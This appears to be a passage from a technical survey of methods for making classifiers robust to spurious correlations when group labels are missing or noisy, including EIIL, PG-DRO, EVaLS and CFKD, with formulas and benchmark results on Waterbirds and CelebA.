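$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-w\,y f(x)}\big)\Big|_{w=1}=-\frac{y f(x)}{1+e^{\,y f(x)}}$$

Suppose a model uses only the background, which matches the label in 950 of 1,000 images, and assigns each prediction a probability of 95%. The derivative is about −0.15 for each of the 950 images and +2.80 for each of the other 50. The derivatives add up to zero, so the model needs no adjustment on the data as a whole. If one environment contains the 950 images and the other contains the 50, the totals are about −140 and +140, and no other split gives totals larger in magnitude.

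The sign of the derivative depends only on whether the model's prediction is correct. In this two-class version, the best split therefore separates the first model's correct predictions from its mistakes, so EIIL has the same weaknesses as error sets. Liu and colleagues also describe EIIL as inferring groups from the errors of an ERM model.

EIIL can find a spurious attribute only if the first model relies on it. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) measured how much the minority group's share differed between EIIL's two environments within each class. The average difference was 28.7 percentage points on datasets with a strong spurious correlation, but 0.8 points in the smaller class of CivilComments and less than 2 points in two of the three MultiNLI classes.

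### Why inference needs outside information

Lin and colleagues argued in 2022 that an algorithm cannot identify the right groups from the data without further information. For example, suppose each image has a shape and a colour, and each independently agrees with the label 90% of the time. One team wants a model that classifies by shape, and another wants one that classifies by colour. Both have the same images and labels, so any algorithm gives both teams the same groups, which are wrong for at least one of them.

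In real data, one attribute may be easier to learn than another. An algorithm that treats the easier one as spurious relies on an assumption about the task. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of coloured digits. A rule that colour is always the shortcut fails if the task changes from naming digits to naming colours.

Lin and colleagues' method uses extra information that accompanies the images, such as timestamps or notes. GIC instead uses a comparison set to find which feature's relation to the label changes. This works only if the useful feature's relation to the label stays the same. If annotators labelled the comparison set by different rules, the relation between bird and label could change as well, and GIC might treat the bird as spurious.

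Han and Zou also built comparison sets by oversampling the mistakes of an ERM model. This adds no information about the task, so it again assumes that the ERM model learned the spurious attribute. With mixup, worst-group accuracy was 85.7% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on CelebA, fairly close to the results with a separate validation set. This assumption evidently holds well enough on these two benchmarks, where researchers already knew that ERM uses the spurious attribute.

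### Images that fit two groups

However good the inference is, an image that shows both land and water has no single correct group. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, replace hard groups with probabilities. Their method, PG-DRO, trains a background classifier on a small set of images with group labels and applies it to the training images. The probability of each background becomes the image's membership $Q_{ig}$ in the group with that background and the image's own label. PG-DRO then minimizes

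$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$$

If the classifier assigns an image of a waterbird on a beach a 40% probability of being on land, 40% of the image's loss counts towards waterbirds on land and 60% towards waterbirds on water. If every probability is 0 or 1, the objective is the same as in ordinary group DRO.

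In 2023, PG-DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 88.7% for Group DRO with true group labels for the whole training set. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the clearer benefit is that PG-DRO needs fewer group labels. With labels on only 5% of the validation set (about 60 images for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA), it still reached 89.2% and 89.4%. Ghosal and Li report that giving each example a probability of belonging to each group worked better than assigning it to a single group, with every method they tried for guessing the groups.

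But probabilities don't stop a large group from contaminating a small one. Suppose the classifier gives each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water a 5% probability of being on land, and each of the 56 waterbirds on land a 95% probability. Each set then contributes the equivalent of about 53 images to the group "waterbirds on land", so about half of that group's weight comes from waterbirds on water, as it would if 5% of hard labels were randomly wrong. PG-DRO works best if the classifier assigns probabilities near 0 or 1 to clear images and intermediate probabilities only to ambiguous ones.

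### Changes within a group

A group can also be clean but unrepresentative, like the blond men without glasses in the earlier CelebA test. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* handles this by letting the distribution within each group vary as well as the group weights:

$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_g Q_g:\ \beta_g\ge0,\ \sum_g\beta_g=1,\ W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

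Here $P_g$ is the training distribution of group $g$, and $\beta_g$ is the group's weight. The distance $W_\infty$ limits how far any image may move in the network's feature space, and the image's label must stay the same. The limit is smaller for larger groups, so images of waterbirds on land may move about eight times as far as images of landbirds on land. When $\epsilon=0$, the set is the same as in group DRO.

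Each training step draws an image from a randomly chosen group and moves the image's feature vector in the direction that raises the loss, up to the limit. The algorithm then uses the loss at the new point to update the group's weight and the model. This objective is an upper bound on the one defined by $\mathcal Q$, since some of the new points may not correspond to any real image.

The paper tested the method by changing the rarest group between training and testing:

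| Dataset and change in the rarest group | Group DRO (%) | Hierarchical sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, turned by 90 degrees in the test | 65.9 | 71.8 |
| Waterbirds, waterfowl in training and seabirds in the test | 91.7 | 93.7 |
| CelebA, no glasses in training and glasses in the test | 59.8 | 72.1 |

Without these changes, the two methods were within about a point of each other, so the extra protection matters mainly when the group changes. The coloured-digit result is uncertain because group DRO's standard deviation there was 8.2 points.

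In the Waterbirds row, group DRO unexpectedly did better with the change than without it (90.6%). The paper attributes this to mislabeling found in earlier work, where three species of landbird are labeled as waterbirds. After correcting those labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the unchanged data and the new method 95.1%. The wrong labels had lowered group DRO's score by more than three points, which is larger than the gap between many competing methods on Waterbirds.

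The method needs true group labels for the whole training set and does not fix mixed groups. Moving an image slightly in feature space does not change its label or its group, so this leaves in place a correlation that group weights cannot remove.

### Finding exceptions in a trained network

Error sets depend on stopping the first model at the right time. Kumar's 2026 perturbation test avoids this by examining a fully trained network. It blurs each image over about a tenth of its width and flags those whose predicted class changes. The test flagged about 70% of the images in both bias-conflicting groups, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

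Rebalancing with these flags raised accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 77.8% to 81.0%, compared with 89.7% when using the true groups, even though the test had found the same share of both groups.

The weights can explain this. After rebalancing, waterbirds on land have about 13% of the total weight, 11 times their original share. Landbirds on water have about 9%, just over twice their original share, because flagged landbirds on land outnumber them by about two to one.

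Kumar used no group labels at any stage, but tried only one dataset and one amount of blur, and didn't compare the blur test with published methods under the same conditions. Blurring a photograph slightly might also change its predicted class for reasons unrelated to its background.

*Let Samples Speak* looks instead at where an image lies among the network's features. If the background dominates those features, a waterbird on land should lie closer to the average landbird than to the average waterbird. The paper proves this in a model with one core feature of size 1, one spurious feature of size $B$, and noise. If a share $\rho$ of the data is bias-aligned, the nearest class average identifies every exception when

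$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1$$

The spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature at $\rho=0.95$, but about 58% stronger at $\rho=0.7$. The model assumes that every image shows its core feature clearly and has a correct label. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" would also lie closer to the wrong average, so this test doesn't distinguish wrong labels from exceptions either.

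Ghaznavi and colleagues go further and try to do without group labels in choosing a model's settings as well. Their 2024 method, EVaLS, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM and divide the validation set in half.
2. In the first half, select the $k$ images with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class.
3. Retrain the network's last layer on the selected images.
4. Use EIIL to divide the second half into two environments, and divide each of them by class.
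5. Repeat the retraining with different values of $k$ and other settings, and keep the version with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

The high-loss images should mostly be exceptions and the low-loss images mostly bias-aligned. Ghaznavi and colleagues prove that, for bell-shaped distributions and under certain conditions, some cutoffs balance the two kinds. The proof doesn't give those cutoffs, so EVaLS has to search for a good $k$.

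| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4 | 47.4 | 18.7 |
| EVaLS, settings chosen with inferred environments | 88.4 | 85.3 | 82.1 |
| EVaLS, settings chosen with true groups | 89.4 | 84.6 | 83.5 |

Replacing the true validation groups with inferred environments lowered scores by at most 1.4 points, and raised them slightly on CelebA. CelebA is the more convincing test because its validation set is about as imbalanced as its training set, so EVaLS had to find the exceptions to the spurious correlation. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds, and Stromberg and colleagues reached 87.4% by retraining the last layer on it without group weights.

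Avoiding group labels can help when only one of several shortcuts has been annotated. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two spurious attributes, the style of a small picture and its colour, and treated only style as known. When colour matched the label 95% of the time, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains the last layer on group-balanced data, had a worst-group accuracy about 35 points lower with groups based on style alone than with groups based on both attributes. EVaLS, without group labels, did better than both DFR with style groups and an EVaLS variant that used style groups to choose its settings.

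Ghaznavi and colleagues regard their results as compatible with Lin and colleagues' argument, because EVaLS reduces a trained network's reliance on whatever shortcut the network has learned, without trying to determine which attributes are spurious. EVaLS also inherits EIIL's limits, so Ghaznavi and colleagues leave out CivilComments and MultiNLI, where EIIL barely separates the groups.

### Where group labels come back in

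Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose settings. In 2021, Liu and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA when they chose its settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. After the drop, both accuracies were below the 72.6% and 47.2% they report for ERM.

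Average accuracy is a poor guide because it barely drops when a setting performs badly on the rarest group. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about one percentage point.

GIC also depends on validation groups, though less heavily. It doesn't train on group labels, but Han and Zou used them to decide when to stop training the final model. Without this early stopping, worst-group accuracy with mixup fell from 86.3% to 80.1% on Waterbirds, from 89.4% to 86.9% on CelebA and from 72.5% to 67.6% on CivilComments. Results without any group labels are likely to be closer to the lower figures.

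A small labelled validation set may not be enough. According to figures that Ghosal and Li cite, Just Train Twice falls to 76.0% on Waterbirds when only 5% of the validation set has group labels. A random sample of that size contains about seven waterbirds on land, so one image changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 14 points. On CelebA, where 5% is about 1,000 images, the result didn't fall.

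### An independent test with very few exceptions

The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, from April 2026, tested correction methods on datasets with very small minority groups. Most of the datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. The study included group DRO and DFR but not GIC, EIIL, PG-DRO, EVaLS or Just Train Twice. It therefore checks the conditions that reweighting needs, but the newer repairs still lack an independent test of this kind.

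The researchers ran each group-based method once with true groups and once with groups from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions behind a model's predictions. The following table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Exceptions to the spurious correlation are rare in both classes of the "symmetric" datasets and in only one class of the "asymmetric" ones. Follicles is a collection of rat ovary images, which the researchers used unmodified.

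| Dataset and shortcut | ERM | Group DRO, true groups | Group DRO, SpRAy groups | DFR, true groups | DFR, SpRAy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 50.0 | 45.2 |
| Smiling faces (watermark), symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 34.1 | 18.8 |
| Tumour tissue (hospital's colour cast), asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 60.5 | 57.5 |
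| Follicles (size) | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 70.8 | 66.7 |

On the tissue images, group DRO did 37 points worse with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones, and worse than ERM. This fits the theory, since up to about a third of the images in SpRAy's larger groups belonged in other groups. On the faces, group DRO did far better with the inferred groups than with the true ones, even though only 20% of the images in one of the inferred minority groups belonged there.

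Better results from less accurately constructed groups are probably due to chance. With two validation images per minority group, measured accuracy on each can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which the researchers say makes model selection inherently unreliable. They also selected models by average accuracy over the groups, which can rise while accuracy on the worst group falls.

Constructing the groups was itself difficult. SpRAy produced no usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions, including both in which gender was the shortcut for hair colour. It sometimes clustered tissue images by a black bar and faces by background colour. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found some of these clusters.

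Another reason for DFR's weak results is that the original networks had usually already fitted all 32 images in its balanced retraining set, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. The paper that introduced DFR recommends retraining on images the network has not seen, but in this study every method used the same data. On the follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network had not yet fitted them all, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of any method tested.

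Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), which doesn't reweight, had the highest average accuracy over the groups in six of nine cases. It edits an image until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. When the edit changes the shortcut, the added image is a new exception to the spurious correlation, so CFKD can work even if a minority group is empty.

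CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher that isn't misled by the shortcut. The study used a second network trained on balanced data, and a team with only the biased data couldn't train one. A human expert could be the teacher instead, but the study didn't test this. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

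### Faults addressed and faults left

The labels in this table are those each method needs in addition to ordinary class labels.

| Method | Labels needed | Fault addressed | Fault left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC-DRO | Groups, possibly mixed; clean validation groups | Groups that mix sample types | Wrong labels with a high loss |
| RAD | Clean validation groups | Random errors in group annotations | Wrong class labels |
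| END | None to select examples | Random errors in class labels | Unclear images with wrong labels |
| POTER | Small clean reference set with groups | Wrong class labels | Groups missing from the reference set |
| GIC | Comparison set, with or without class labels; validation groups for early stopping | Inaccurate group inference | Bias-aligned images that resemble exceptions |
| EIIL | Usually validation groups | Missing training groups | Mistakes with other causes |
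| PG-DRO | Small set with groups | Images that fit two groups | Small probabilities that add up across a large group |
| Hierarchical ambiguity sets | True groups for all training images | Changes within a group | Mixed or wrong groups |
| Perturbation test | None | Need to stop the first model early | Many bias-aligned images among those flagged |
| EVaLS | None | Need for validation groups | Attributes the first model doesn't rely on |
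| CFKD | Teacher's judgement of edited images | Too few exceptions, or none | Shortcuts that the edits don't reveal |
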